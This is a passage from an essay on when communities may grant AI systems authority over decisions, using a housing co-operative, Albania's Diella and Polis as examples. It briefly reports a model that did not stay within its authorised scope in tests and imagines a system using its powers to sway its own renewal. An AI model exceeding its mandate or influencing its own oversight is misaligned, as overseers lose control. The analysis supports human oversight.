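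The third condition is hard to meet for several reasons. Nobody can trace a decision by inspecting the millions of numbers inside a neural network, and researchers can only partly explain why these networks work as well as they do. Officials and the public often misjudge what the systems can do. Failures can be sudden and hard to foresee. Suppliers may keep the details secret. The co-operative could deal with secrecy in its contract and train its board members, but it could do little about the other problems.

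Defenders of the argument accept some uses of machine learning by public bodies. Some steps in official decisions never came with reasons. A police officer who matches a driver's face to the photograph on a licence doesn't explain how she did it, so no explanation is lost if a camera does the matching. A system that replaces reasoned decisions can still be legitimate, but the community must decide openly and for stated reasons to adopt it, and appeals must go to people who give reasons and do not rely on machine learning themselves. It also matters whether people have time to check what the system recommends.

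This solution sets a rather low standard for the system. A household that is twentieth in line for repairs cannot learn why from the reasons for buying the system, and would have to appeal to find out. Where possible, a simpler remedy is to use a system that applies written rules. It can give a reason specific to the household, such as "No health risk, no loss of heating or water, reported on 3 March", which anyone can check. A large language model could write an equally clear explanation for any decision, but the explanation might not describe what actually produced the decision.

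### Whether a machine puts anyone below anyone else

Even if an AI system gave perfect reasons, it would have a power over the households that none of them had. Some philosophers object to unequal power as such, however well people use it:

1. The members of a community are equals, and none of them should be subordinate to another.
2. If some people have more say than others over decisions that bind everyone, the others are subordinate to them.
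3. Therefore, everyone should have an equal say over such decisions.
4. When an AI system decides, members do not have that say.
5. Therefore, a community should not let an AI system decide.

Niko Kolodny is the philosopher most closely associated with the concern about subordination. Thomas Christiano argues that equality must also be public, which Rost summarises as the requirement that institutions treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise.

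The argument has a gap between its third and fifth steps. If the system makes the decisions for all 400 households, the households are equal in that none of them has a say. The system is also not a neighbour who can look down on them. Being ruled by it might then be more like living with the weather, which restricts everyone but doesn't make anyone another person's inferior.

The comparison with the weather fails if somebody controls the system. Suppose the system compares projects by adding up what each is worth to every household. The lift is worth 1.2 units to each older household, and the play area is worth 1 unit to each family. With equal weights, the play area wins by 240 to 192. If the supplier gives older households a weight of 1.5, the lift wins by 288 to 240. Whoever sets that weight has more say over the budget than any household, and may not live in the co-operative.

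A promise from the supplier to leave the number alone would not help much. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Rost also discusses, holds that people are dominated when somebody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. On this view, a tenant whose landlord could evict her on a whim is unfree even if the landlord is kind. The households would likewise be subject to the supplier if it could change the system without their consent, and to any board member who could quietly rewrite the system's instructions.

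Members could reduce this kind of subordination by voting on the weights, keeping the system at a fixed version, and requiring several people to approve any change. If these controls worked, and households could see that the system treated them as equals, the objection about subordination would be much weaker. But there would still be something wrong with a community whose members were equal only because none of them had a say.

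### Authorising policy by vote

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, tries to identify what would be missing by imagining an AI system called Landru, which drafts policy from data about the whole population. Its proposals are so much better than the politicians' own that they begin to adopt them unchanged. When a politician goes against Landru's advice, with bad results, the angry citizens vote to let Landru decide everything from then on.

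Slater assumes that Landru governs well and gives people what they want, so any remaining objection must be about something else. For Slater, it is the lack of authorisation. An assistant who orders new furniture without asking wrongs the employer, even if the employer would have ordered the same furniture. If the employer had told the assistant to decide everything, the order would wrong nobody, but the decision still would not be the employer's own.

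Slater explains the value of authorisation through autonomy. On the philosopher Ben Colburn's account, people are autonomous if they decide for themselves what is valuable and live by it, through decisions that make them responsible for how their lives go. Slater extends this account to groups. The citizens under Landru no longer decide for themselves how to live together, even though they chose to stop doing so.

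On Slater's view, an AI system can still draft policy as long as the public authorises the result, perhaps by a vote. Authorisation has to be regular, because autonomy is a feature of a person's life over time and a single vote cannot provide it. It also has to be informed, because people who know nothing about a policy or the reasons for it cannot be responsible for choosing it. Slater therefore requires AI whose reasons people can understand, though not every voter has to understand them directly if some members of the community can explain them to the rest.

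Slater leaves open how often people should vote, and on how much at a time. This matters for the co-operative, which could vote on every budget or only once a year on whether the system should go on setting budgets. Only the first is clearly ratification. However often members vote, a vote expresses the autonomy of the group, and 240 households can authorise a policy that the other 160 opposed. That may be tolerable for a play area, but it is much less so when the policy is about whether a particular household keeps its home.

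### The Non-Delegable Core

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue that a state cannot legitimately delegate some decisions to AI at all, however capable the AI becomes. They call these decisions the Non-Delegable Core. It covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or call for moral judgement in circumstances that nobody could fully specify in advance. Their argument has four steps:

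1. Legitimate authority requires somebody who bears responsibility for its use, and whom others can sanction, remove or overrule.
2. People can inspect and audit an AI system, but the system cannot bear responsibility.
3. For decisions in the core, the responsible person must take part in the act of deciding. Supervising from a distance or reviewing results afterwards is not enough.
4. Therefore, an AI system may not make those decisions.

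The argument applies even if AI decides well. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom, but a critic could reply that better computers might acquire them. Engin and colleagues take no position on whether computers could. They expect good performance to make the problem worse, because people find it harder to second-guess a system that is usually right and so in practice let it decide.

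In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government sent people automated notices that they owed it money, and gradually removed human review of the notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The case shows how responsibility can get lost, but it is weaker evidence that a capable system would need a human to decide every case, because Robodebt also got the debts wrong.

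Engin and colleagues argue that decisions belong in the core because rules written in advance don't cover them adequately. This is their answer to the objection that people have still decided if, for example, the members' meeting sets the rules for eviction from the co-operative and the system only applies them. When a system applies a principle to circumstances that the people who wrote it did not foresee, those people have not decided the result.

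Suppose the co-operative's rule is eviction after six months' unpaid rent and two written warnings. A member falls seriously ill, spends those six months in hospital and never opens the letters. The rule as written would evict her, but the people who voted for it were not thinking of a case like hers, and it would be odd to say that they had decided it. The rejoinder is persuasive here. It is less persuasive for a decision that is irreversible but routine, such as deleting old applications on a date that members have fixed. Nothing unexpected need happen, and the people who chose the date can properly answer for the deletion. The rejoinder therefore supports keeping a person involved wherever a case might need judgement. This is a narrower requirement than the four criteria taken separately.

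Adding a second AI system to check the first would not satisfy Engin and colleagues either, because the chain of authorisation would be longer but still would not end at a person. The objection they take most seriously is that a good algorithm can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this, but reply that these improvements do not settle who answers for the system's decisions. They do not fully confront the harm this position could cause. If a human panel makes more mistakes than the system would have made, some people will suffer wrongful decisions so that somebody can be responsible for them. Using the system to assist the panel could reduce that harm, and their argument allows it. Engin and colleagues also say that a state fails the public if it refuses to use a capable system.

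The disagreement with Slater is over whether members may give an AI system standing permission to decide cases. When members read a policy drafted by the system, discuss it and vote it into force, people have made the decision, and both sides could be satisfied. Slater allows that in some contexts the public might only need to set a general direction, which could include a vote to let the system decide individual cases for a year. If Engin and colleagues are right, no such vote could cover decisions in the core, because members would have authorised the system but no person would have decided the cases.

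### Four questions to ask about a decision

These arguments give different reasons for limiting an AI system, but they draw attention to much the same features of a decision. A community can turn those features into four questions, with each answer setting a ceiling on the system's authority:

1. Does the decision affect members' basic rights, such as their safety or their right to stay in their home? If so, the system should at most recommend.
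2. Can people undo it? If not, the system should at most decide subject to ratification. If the decision also affects basic rights, the system should only summarise.
3. Do members disagree about values, or only about facts? If they disagree about values, the ceiling is again ratification.
4. Can somebody state the reasons for it in terms that members can check? If not, the system should at most recommend, and people who follow the recommendation must be able to give reasons of their own.

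If the four answers set different limits on the system's authority, the strictest limit applies. If all four are favourable, the system may decide within limits, subject to human reversal. No answer allows it to make final decisions. Only the argument from results, taken by itself, could support giving it that power. Slater requires the public to renew its authorisation, the publicity argument requires an appeal to people who give reasons, and the Non-Delegable Core is based on an account of authority that requires a responsible human to be able to correct mistakes.

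The ceilings are matters of judgement, and another community might reasonably set one of them a step higher or lower. A system that performs worse than the board should have less authority than the test permits, and the objections to the argument from results do not refute this point. People have to answer the questions themselves, because a system that classified its own decisions would set the limits of its own power.

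| Decision | Basic rights affected? | Can people undo it? | What members disagree about | Can somebody state the reasons? | Highest degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair order | Only if there is a danger | Mostly, until the work is done | Facts, once they have agreed on priorities | Yes, under written rules | Decide within limits, subject to human reversal |
| Budget split | Rarely | Not after the money is spent | Values | Yes | Decide subject to ratification |
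| Rent rules | Yes, if a rise could force a household out | Partly | Values | Yes | Recommend |
| Eviction | Yes | Hardly ever | Both | Not fully by rules written in advance | Summarise |

The system can decide the order of repairs because members have already agreed on the priorities. The remaining questions are mostly factual, and the board can still change the order the next day. Dangerous faults are an exception. If water is running into a light fitting, a mistake could injure someone, and changing the order later wouldn't undo the injury. The co-operative could let the system move a reported danger up the list by itself, but require a person to decide that a danger can wait.

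Danaher and the defenders of publicity would accept this arrangement more readily if the system applied the written rules than if it ranked requests by a score learned from past repairs. Someone who cared only about results would pick whichever version got urgent work done sooner. The Non-Delegable Core hardly applies to a single ordinary repair, but Engin and colleagues extend it to patterns across many decisions, which somebody must monitor and have the power to correct. Suppose each of the 160 older households makes one request a year and waits three days longer than a family with an equally urgent one. Together they would wait an extra 480 days a year, but few people would appeal over a three-day delay.

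The theories conflict more over the budget split. The case from results gives some reason to let the system decide within limits without asking the meeting, because it might protect the 160 older households better than a vote would. Estlund's objection is a reason against this, since the households disagree about what the money is for, and being good at estimating the cost of a lift does not entitle the system to settle that disagreement. Slater would be satisfied with an informed vote on the system's draft. Engin and colleagues might not be, if dividing the money calls for moral judgement that members could not specify in advance and the meeting approves the draft unread. Ratification is a reasonable upper limit on the system's role as long as members have a real chance to reject the draft. It does not stop the families from outvoting everyone else, so the co-operative also needs a fair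 rule for dividing the money.

**Rent rules.** Suppose the co-operative needs another €40,000 a year. It could charge every household €100 more, or exempt the 100 poorest and charge the other 300 about €133 each. An AI system can work out both figures and estimate how many households would fall behind with their rent, but the choice between them depends on what members owe each other. So far this resembles the budget, and Slater would probably allow the system to draft a rule for members to ratify. But a rent rise could force somebody out of their home, and if the meeting repealed the rule a year later, that would not help a household that had already moved out. Under the test, therefore, the system may only make recommendations, so that people write the rule and have to think about who might be unable to pay. Once they have adopted it, the system could calculate each household's rent, and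 a person would hear any claim of hardship.

**Eviction** meets every criterion of the Non-Delegable Core, so a human panel should decide it, and the law may also require a court decision. The AI system may set out the payments, the warnings and the household's replies, but it should not recommend an outcome. Board members who have to justify departing from a system's advice tend to stop departing from it, and a mistake here could take away somebody's home.

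The case from results is more troubling here than for the other three decisions. Panel members may be judging a neighbour they dislike, and an AI system that has never met her might treat her more fairly. Slater's argument offers her little protection, because it concerns the group's autonomy, and the group could vote to let the system evict people. The publicity argument does better, because it entitles her to reasons about her own case. The panel could use the system to make its decisions fairer without giving it any authority to decide. Before the panel meets, the system could list earlier cases with similar arrears and their outcomes. If the panel had let five other households pay in instalments, it would have to explain to her why she could not.

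## Authorising the system and limiting its powers

The four questions determine the maximum authority an AI system can have over a decision, but someone still has to grant that authority. An executive can appoint the system by decree, as happened in Albania, though that decree settled very little. A legislature can pass a statute, or an association can adopt a bylaw. The members can vote on the system directly or leave the choice to a randomly selected assembly of members. A human candidate can stand for office on a promise to do what an AI system recommends.

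### Diella, a minister by decree

Diella started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for public documents and services. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, according to a government description quoted in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. That month Prime Minister Edi Rama, who had just won a fourth term, presented it as a member of his new cabinet. According to the newspaper Dawn, he promised that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders, in which companies bid for state contracts, and that this would make the tenders "100-percent corruption-free".

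Diella's legal basis fell far short of what had been promised. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out that Diella was not on the list when President Bajram Begaj approved the cabinet on 15 September. His decree instead made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The mission on the Council of Ministers' website, as quoted by Java News, covers access to services, digital documents and wider use of AI, but does not mention tenders. Diella had no standing of its own in parliament either. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama gave up some of his own speaking time for its address, reasoning that the decree had made him responsible for the system.

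In October 2025 DW found no evidence that Diella had a real part in any decision. The government had disclosed nothing about Diella's training data, code or human supervisors, and an IT specialist called it "just a chatbot". Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, described it the same way in February 2026. The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, brought the court case. She says she agreed to their use only for the e-Albania assistant and only for one year. The government rejects her claim.

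The objection to an AI minister rests on Article 100 of Albania's constitution. According to DW, it requires members of the Council of Ministers to be natural persons, who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the president's decrees. They argued that he had created a new ministerial structure, and given Rama a responsibility, without a constitutional or legal basis.

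On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority and left the decrees in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reported. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises the court's full reasons, published on 9 November. The decrees addressed one person, Rama, and laid down no general rules, so the court could not review them as legislation. The members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute about the powers of other institutions. The court also could not examine whether Diella was eligible to be a minister, because nobody had appointed it to the cabinet. Legally, it was a platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently.

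The court therefore never considered the merits of the objection. *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026) reports that two judges dissented because they thought the court should have done so. In their view, the office requires a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and the government could not excuse the title by calling it a matter of image.

This ruling offers little support for appointing an AI system, because the court held that using a technological tool cannot create, enlarge, transfer or replace a public power. An official who relies on Diella to judge a tender is still the one deciding. But the decrees escaped review largely because they granted so little power. Rama could announce a minister for tenders without giving his opponents a grant of power to challenge. The co-operative's members would likewise have little to challenge if the board announced an "AI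 manager" without defining the job.

The court also set conditions for using AI to exercise public power. Its use must have a clear and predictable legal basis, especially where the results affect people's rights. Humans must oversee the system and be able to suspend it if somebody may have tampered with its data. A year earlier, two Albanian civil-society organisations, KShH and SCiDEV (2025), had found that the country fell short of these conditions. The government's AI methodology was non-binding guidance, and the existing instruments provided no mechanism for oversight or liability.

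Prosecutors meanwhile suspect leaders of AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella and runs the state's digital services, of corrupting the kind of process Diella was supposed to clean up. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors had charged AKSHI's director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. The authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets but had not yet indicted anyone. By November the director had left the post and had to report to the special prosecutors, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*.

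The suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development, and the accusations concern people's conduct, not the system's output. The accusations still count against the idea that using a machine removes human interests from a decision. Tika argues in *Albania's AI minister* that the real power lies with those who design and deploy the system. A company that loses a tender would see a decision made by an algorithm, and the government could deny responsibility for it.

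Mapo's *Diella futet në çdo hallkë të tenderëve* reports that in November 2026 Rama presented a new model of public procurement in which Diella will have a part at every stage, from the bidders' documents to the price ceiling and the evaluation of offers. A second system, Gjoni, will join it. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* quotes Rama as saying that, contrary to the first plan, anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually. This promise is more modest than his 2025 one. Diella's authority over tenders is still unclear, because a part in evaluating offers could mean anything from summarising them to choosing the winner.

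### Bulgaria's advisers

Bulgaria gave its AI systems a more modest title and stated their limits from the start. In June 2026 Ivan Vasilev, the minister of innovation, launched an informal advisory council made up only of AI systems. BNT News' *Ivan Vasilev hired an advisor who never sleeps and never lobbies* (2026) describes him recruiting the first member, a humanoid robot called Robert, on stage at a technology conference. The council cannot make decisions or replace anyone, and Vasilev said responsibility would stay entirely with people.

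A minister may ask almost anyone for advice, so a council like this needs much less authorisation than a minister for tenders. Its membership still matters because the ministry hopes for advice free of political interests and institutional bias, yet Vasilev picks the advisers, and Robert's reply to the invitation included praise for Vasilev's leadership. The council's informality makes it easy to create, but also makes it easy for officials to rely on it too much. If they began to follow its recommendations as a matter of course, as happened with the workplace systems that Lee and colleagues studied, the change would not require amending any document, and people outside the ministry might not notice.

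### Bylaws, votes and assemblies

For an association, a bylaw avoids the main faults of the Albanian decrees. It can state exactly what the system may do, it applies to everyone, and the board can't rewrite it alone. Households that think the system has exceeded its powers can cite the provision they think was broken. A statute does the same for a town or a country. However, representatives may pass a statute that no voter had in mind when electing them, and bylaws are slow to change. The co-operative could put the system's powers in the bylaw and technical details, such as the model version, in an annex that is quicker to amend.

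A members' vote authorises the system more directly, but the result depends on who turns up. If 120 of the 400 households vote and 61 say yes, about 15% of households have authorised a system that binds everybody. A quorum of 200 households would raise that to at least 25%, but the families could still outvote the older residents.

The co-operative could therefore require a majority within each group, at least 121 families and 81 older households. This would let 81 older households block a system that the other 319 households want. Such a veto would be hard to defend for repairs, where the two groups mostly want the same thing. It is more reasonable for a system that drafts the budget, because the older residents would be accepting a continuing arrangement whose effects they can't reverse by themselves. Even then, a veto would leave the existing board in charge, and the families elect most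 of its members.

An assembly chosen by lot can give the question more time than most members have. Taiwan used one to deliberate on scam advertisements. If the co-operative drew 40 households in a simple lottery, it would expect 16 older ones but could easily get anywhere from 10 to 22. Drawing 24 families and 16 older households separately removes that risk. The assembly could question the supplier, try the system out and hear from people who don't want it.

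How much the assembly's conclusion counts is a separate choice. Ovadya and colleagues set out the options in a scale called the Democracy Levels. At level 0 the board decides alone, and at level 1 it hears the assembly's advice but need not follow it. At level 2 the assembly's charter takes effect unless the board amends or vetoes it, and at level 3 the charter binds the board. At level 4 a binding process starts automatically whenever a stated condition arises, and at level 5 members also control how such processes run.

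Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up this scale with a poor process, because the community would be stuck with a badly made decision. They judge the process partly on whether participants are representative and informed, and on whether it can withstand manipulation. They also ask whether the authority can bind itself. If a board promises to honour the assembly's charter but the bylaws still let the board overrule any committee, the assembly is at level 1 despite the promise.

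Even a binding assembly leaves 360 households without a say in who governs them. The strongest combination for the co-operative is probably to have an assembly draft the charter, put it to a vote of all the members, and make the approved version a bylaw. This takes months, but a trial in which the system only summarises would need much less formal procedure.

### Candidates who promise to follow an AI

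In 2024, two candidates tried to give AI systems a role in government without a change in the law. Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood for the British Parliament in Brighton Pavilion as the human behind AI Steve, a chatbot that discussed policy with residents. He promised to vote in Parliament for what residents supported through the system. He received 179 votes, about 0.3% of those cast. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, Victor Miller ran for mayor on a promise to carry out the decisions of a chatbot named VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen). He received 327 votes in the August primary, about 3%, and did not advance to the general election.

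These results are weak evidence about voters' attitudes to AI. Candidates without a large party behind them usually do badly, and we can't tell from the votes whether people disliked the chatbot or were indifferent to the candidate. The two promises also differed, because Endacott's system was supposed to find out what residents wanted, while Miller's was supposed to make the decisions.

In both cases the voters would have authorised a person, not an AI system. Endacott could have ignored AI Steve on his first day in Parliament, and his constituents could have done nothing about it until the next election. Of the five degrees, such a candidate's system has only the power to recommend, and its recommendations are final only if the candidate keeps a personal promise to follow them.

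Candidates who promise to follow an AI system could cause more trouble by keeping the promise than by breaking it. Suppose they win four of the seven seats on the co-operative's board. The system now controls every board vote, including votes on rents and evictions, although no member has seen a charter for it. Nobody has capped its spending or decided what it must leave alone. Members can still end the arrangement by electing different people, so it is a tolerable way to find out whether anyone wants such a system.

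### Fixed rules and judgement

However the co-operative grants the mandate, it must decide which limits to build into ordinary software and which to leave to the AI system's interpretation. Schneider observes in *Constitutional agents for online governance* that every government combines fixed rules with somebody's judgement. A rule that 51% of the vote wins always gives the same result for the same votes, while a judge's ruling can take context into account.

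Schneider used to think that a self-governing online community needed fixed software at its base, because otherwise power shifts to whoever runs the servers. But such systems are hard to build, people find ways to follow the rules as written while defeating their purpose, and complicated systems put technical experts back in charge. Schneider now suggests, reluctantly, that the base could be a "constitutional agent", an AI system with administrative powers that follows a constitution written in ordinary language. Members could amend the constitution without a programmer and limit the agent with fixed checks, such as a supermajority vote that overrides it.

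A constitution written in ordinary language would appeal to a housing co-operative, since few of its members can read code. But an agent that interprets its constitution also interprets the limits on its own power, and writing those limits down does not ensure that the agent will obey them. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) relayed that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

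The co-operative should therefore leave judgement to the system only where a mistake would do little harm, and enforce all other limits from outside it. The system has to use judgement to tell whether a brown stain is a fresh leak or old damage, but the bank can refuse any payment over €500 without relying on the system's judgement. Similarly, the system can't use rent records it has no password for, and it stops on the expiry date if the account that pays for it closes that day.

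It is better to require a two-thirds majority, or 267 of the 400 households, to widen the system's powers, but only a simple majority to narrow them. The families would then need votes from at least 27 older households to extend its authority. If stopping the system also took a two-thirds majority, 266 households could want to overrule it and fail.

### A draft charter

The co-operative's charter could be as short as this:

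| Clause | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The system keeps the repair list in the order of priority that members have agreed, and drafts the yearly budget. |
| Authority | It decides the order of ordinary repairs, and the board may reverse it. Its budget has no effect until members ratify it. It may recommend rent rules. On anything else it may only summarise. |
| Spending | It may approve repairs up to €500 each, €1,000 a week and €20,000 a year. |
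| Forbidden subjects | It may not recommend an outcome in an eviction, decide that a danger can wait, or advise on its own mandate. |
| Changes | No one person may change its instructions or its model. A change that alters more than 5% of test decisions needs a members' vote. |
| Conflicts of interest | Nobody with a stake in a pending decision may change the system, and its supplier may not bid for the co-operative's other contracts. |
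| Expiry | The mandate ends after one year unless members renew it. |

Members can notice when the system starts doing something else if its purpose is narrow. Albania had at least two purposes for Diella, since Rama's promise was about tenders and the published mission was about digital services, so nobody could say whether it was within its mandate. A purpose such as "to improve life in the co-operative" would be no better, because it would cover almost anything.

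As a model for this restraint, Audrey Tang and Caroline Green propose in the University of Oxford's *Civic AI* that AI systems behave like the local *kami* Tang has described. Such a system should respond to the people it cares for, recognise when it has done enough, and put the community's relationships before its own survival. A co-operative cannot confirm that a model has this disposition by asking it, so these ideas are most useful as a guide to drafting. The purpose clause should describe a job that can be finished, and the expiry clause should take effect whether or not the system cooperates.

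The authority clause follows the ceilings from the four questions. Ovadya and colleagues define a scope of authority as a set of powers, the domains they apply to, and any outside constraints, such as the law. Communities easily forget to specify the domains, and a system with the power to "set priorities" might then apply it to repairs this year and to the waiting list for flats the next. The last sentence of the clause prevents this by giving the system the lowest degree of authority over anything members did not mention.

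A single spending cap is not enough. If the only limit were €500 per repair, the system could approve 300 repairs at €450 each and spend €135,000, more than the whole common budget. The yearly cap prevents that. The weekly cap limits how much the system can misspend before anyone checks, which is €2,000 if the board is away for a fortnight. Contractors will also learn the per-repair limit, and one could bill a €1,400 job as three jobs of about €467, so the charter's annex should count all work on the same fault as one repair.

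Forbidden subjects are hard to define because a system can use its other powers to similar effect. A system barred from decisions about evictions could still punish households with rent arrears by putting them all at the bottom of the repair list. Barring a topic therefore also means keeping data on that topic out of other decisions. The system also should not draft the board's report on whether to renew its mandate, even if it drafts every other report, because it could use the draft to influence the decision.

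### Who may change the prompt or the model

The system's behaviour depends on its instructions, or prompt, which the co-operative controls, and on a model that it usually does not control. The prompt is easier to govern. One sentence in it, such as "heating failures come before older requests", can matter as much as a bylaw, so two officers should approve every edit and publish it to the members. Changes that the community has approved may also be delayed or never made. At Social.coop, a democratically run social network to which Schneider belongs, the technical team sometimes carries out the community's decisions very slowly or not at all. A deadline of, say, 14 days would help the co-operative's members to tell a delay from a refusal.

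Members could also write the instructions themselves. The best-known precedent is Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Ovadya and colleagues describe how a roughly representative sample of the United States public proposed and rated principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, altered the wording slightly and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the clauses to train a released model. The public's principles therefore affected the model's training, which a user's prompt can't do, but the company chose which of them to use in its product. This looks most like level 1 on the Democracy Levels.

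A co-operative of 400 households can't expect a supplier to train a model on its principles. The co-operative can write a prompt, but the prompt operates on top of whatever the supplier has trained into the model. Schneider imagines a platform imposing a "meta-constitution" on the communities it hosts, and a commercial supplier is in a similar position. If the supplier's principles conflict with the co-operative's, the supplier's may well prevail. Miller's campaign ran into this problem before anyone voted, when OpenAI took down the original VIC chatbot, his proposed decision-maker, under its rules against political campaigning.

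A routine update can replace the decision-maker less visibly. The households vote for the system based on how it behaved in a trial, and that behaviour depends on both the model and the prompt. If the supplier then replaces the model but keeps its name, the charter, the prompt and the web page stay the same, but the system may rank fifth a request it would previously have ranked first. The households would then have a decision-maker they had not voted for. The supplier needn't intend this, or even know that the co-operative exists.

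The co-operative can measure the difference before it accepts an update. Suppose it keeps 200 old repair requests as a test. It runs them through the current version twice, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and 4 requests (2%) change priority class between the two runs. It then runs them through the new version, and 24 (12%) change class, so the update has probably altered how the system judges repairs. The co-operative should also check which requests moved. If 18 of the 24 came from older residents and dropped down the list, although older residents made only 80 of the 200 requests, the update has changed who benefits from the system.

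Voting on every update would exhaust members. Under the draft charter's 5% rule, a failed test triggers a binding vote whether or not the board wants one, as at level 4 of the Democracy Levels. Two officers can approve smaller changes. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of an update and keep the old version running until members have voted. If the supplier withdraws the old version sooner, the system should only summarise until the vote.

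Running an openly available model on the co-operative's own computer, as Tang proposes, would stop outsiders from changing the model. But the co-operative would then have to repair and secure the computer itself, and the resident who volunteers for that job would gain much of the power the supplier lost. Schneider reports research suggesting that AI in governance mostly shifts effort from running a community's affairs to managing the bots. For a repair list that a caretaker could keep in a notebook, testing updates may take more time than the system saves.

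### Conflicts of interest and expiry

The people closest to the system have the best opportunity to manipulate it. Rama once said, half joking, that Diella "is very loyal to her father" (Tirana Times, *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use*, 2026). A system that judges tenders should have no such loyalty, least of all to the head of the government spending the money. AKSHI's position was awkward even apart from the criminal allegations, because it both ran Diella and issued its own tenders. If Diella had evaluated every tender, it would have judged its own operator's purchases.

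In the co-operative, most conflicts of interest will be small and unavoidable, because everyone who could maintain the system also lives in a flat that needs repairs. An officer whose own request is pending should let somebody else edit the priority rules. The supplier needs a stricter rule that bars it from other contracts. If it also sold lifts, or took a commission from the contractor, members would have reason to doubt every budget that put the lift before the play area. The bar is a minor restriction in a town with several lift companies, but it could be a serious one in a remote community where only one firm can do both jobs.

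If the system's authorisation has an expiry date, its supporters have to make their case again to renew it. Without one, opponents have to campaign to end the arrangement, and a system that has become mediocre can continue for years because nobody is angry enough to do so. Bisha says her contract with the Albanian authorities let them use her face and voice for a set purpose and for one year. The decrees put no comparable limit on the office that the avatar went on to hold.

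The second vote will be less free than the first if the co-operative has forgotten how to manage without the system. Once the caretaker has retired and the old list is lost, members may renew a mandate they dislike because repairs would be thrown into disorder without it. The charter could require staff to keep the repair list by hand for one month each year. Members would then know what ending the mandate involves and could compare a month of human decisions with the system's.

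## Turning members' views into a proposal

The co-operative's draft charter lets the AI system write the yearly budget, which members then ratify. The system first has to find out what 400 households want, and its method can favour one group before the members' meeting votes. Somebody chooses whom to ask, what form the answers may take, how to combine them and who checks the result. Any of these choices can leave out a household's view without anyone having rejected it.

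### Whom to ask

Unlike a housing co-operative, which can invite every household, a country has to select who takes part. In 2024, fraudsters flooded Taiwan's internet with AI-generated advertisements in which trusted public figures seemed to recommend investments and cures. The organisers of a deliberation on the problem sent text messages to 200,000 randomly selected people, and 447 people, drawn by lot to match the country's demographics, took part. Tang says they met online in 44 rooms of about ten. AI systems transcribed the discussions, sorted the arguments and pointed out where participants agreed, but made no decisions. Tang reports that 85% of participants endorsed the main package of recommendations and that the rest said they could live with it. Tang also reports that advertisements impersonating real people fell by 94% within a year.

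All these figures come from an organiser. The 85% describes people who had already heard each other out, so it doesn't estimate what the whole country thought. Tang credits the 94% to giving people a voice, but the recommendations could only reduce the advertisements once somebody had turned them into rules and enforced them. Comparing one year with another can't separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of whatever the government and the platforms would have done anyway. The lottery could match participants to the country's demographics, but people who had become wary of unexpected text messages because of scams may well have ignored the invitation.

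In early 2025, Bowling Green, a city in Kentucky, opened its consultation to everybody and asked residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. The organisers reported nearly 8,000 participants, about 4,000 ideas and more than a million votes on those ideas. The participants were self-selected, and most of them voted on only a small share of the ideas. If every participant had voted on every idea, there would have been about 32 million votes, so roughly 97% of the possible votes were missing.

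An AI's influence over the proposal also depends on how members give their views. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026), an account of a workshop in Seoul, describes a project in which an AI moderator interviewed 81,000 people and followed up on whatever they raised. Some people at the workshop warned that such a moderator has real power over the result, because it decides what to ask, what to remember and how to convey the answers. It has much less of this power if members vote on short, fixed statements, but the community then learns less about why people want what they want.

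### Polis

Polis, the open-source software that Bowling Green used, collects votes on short statements. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues describe the method they developed in *Polis* (2021). The organisers write a prompt, such as "What should we spend money on this year?", and can add a few statements to start with. Members see one statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit their own statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to each other, which makes it harder to drag the conversation off topic.

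The software records the votes in a table with a row for each member and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Where a member hasn't seen a statement, the software fills the gap with the average vote on it. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

With 50 statements, each remaining member's votes place them at a point in a 50-dimensional space. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, reduces this space to a two-dimensional map that keeps as much of the variation as possible. K-means clustering then divides the members into two to five opinion groups, so that each member is near the centre of their own group. Polis forms these groups from the votes alone, without using the wording of the statements or personal details such as members' ages or whether they have children.

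Finally, Polis scores each statement by how far all the groups agree with it:

score = the product, over all groups, of (agreements in the group + 1) / (votes in the group + 2)

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, part of Polis's documentation, gives the same formula. Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group would agree with the statement. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anyone in the group has voted and stop the first few votes from counting too much. A pass counts as a vote but not as an agreement, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

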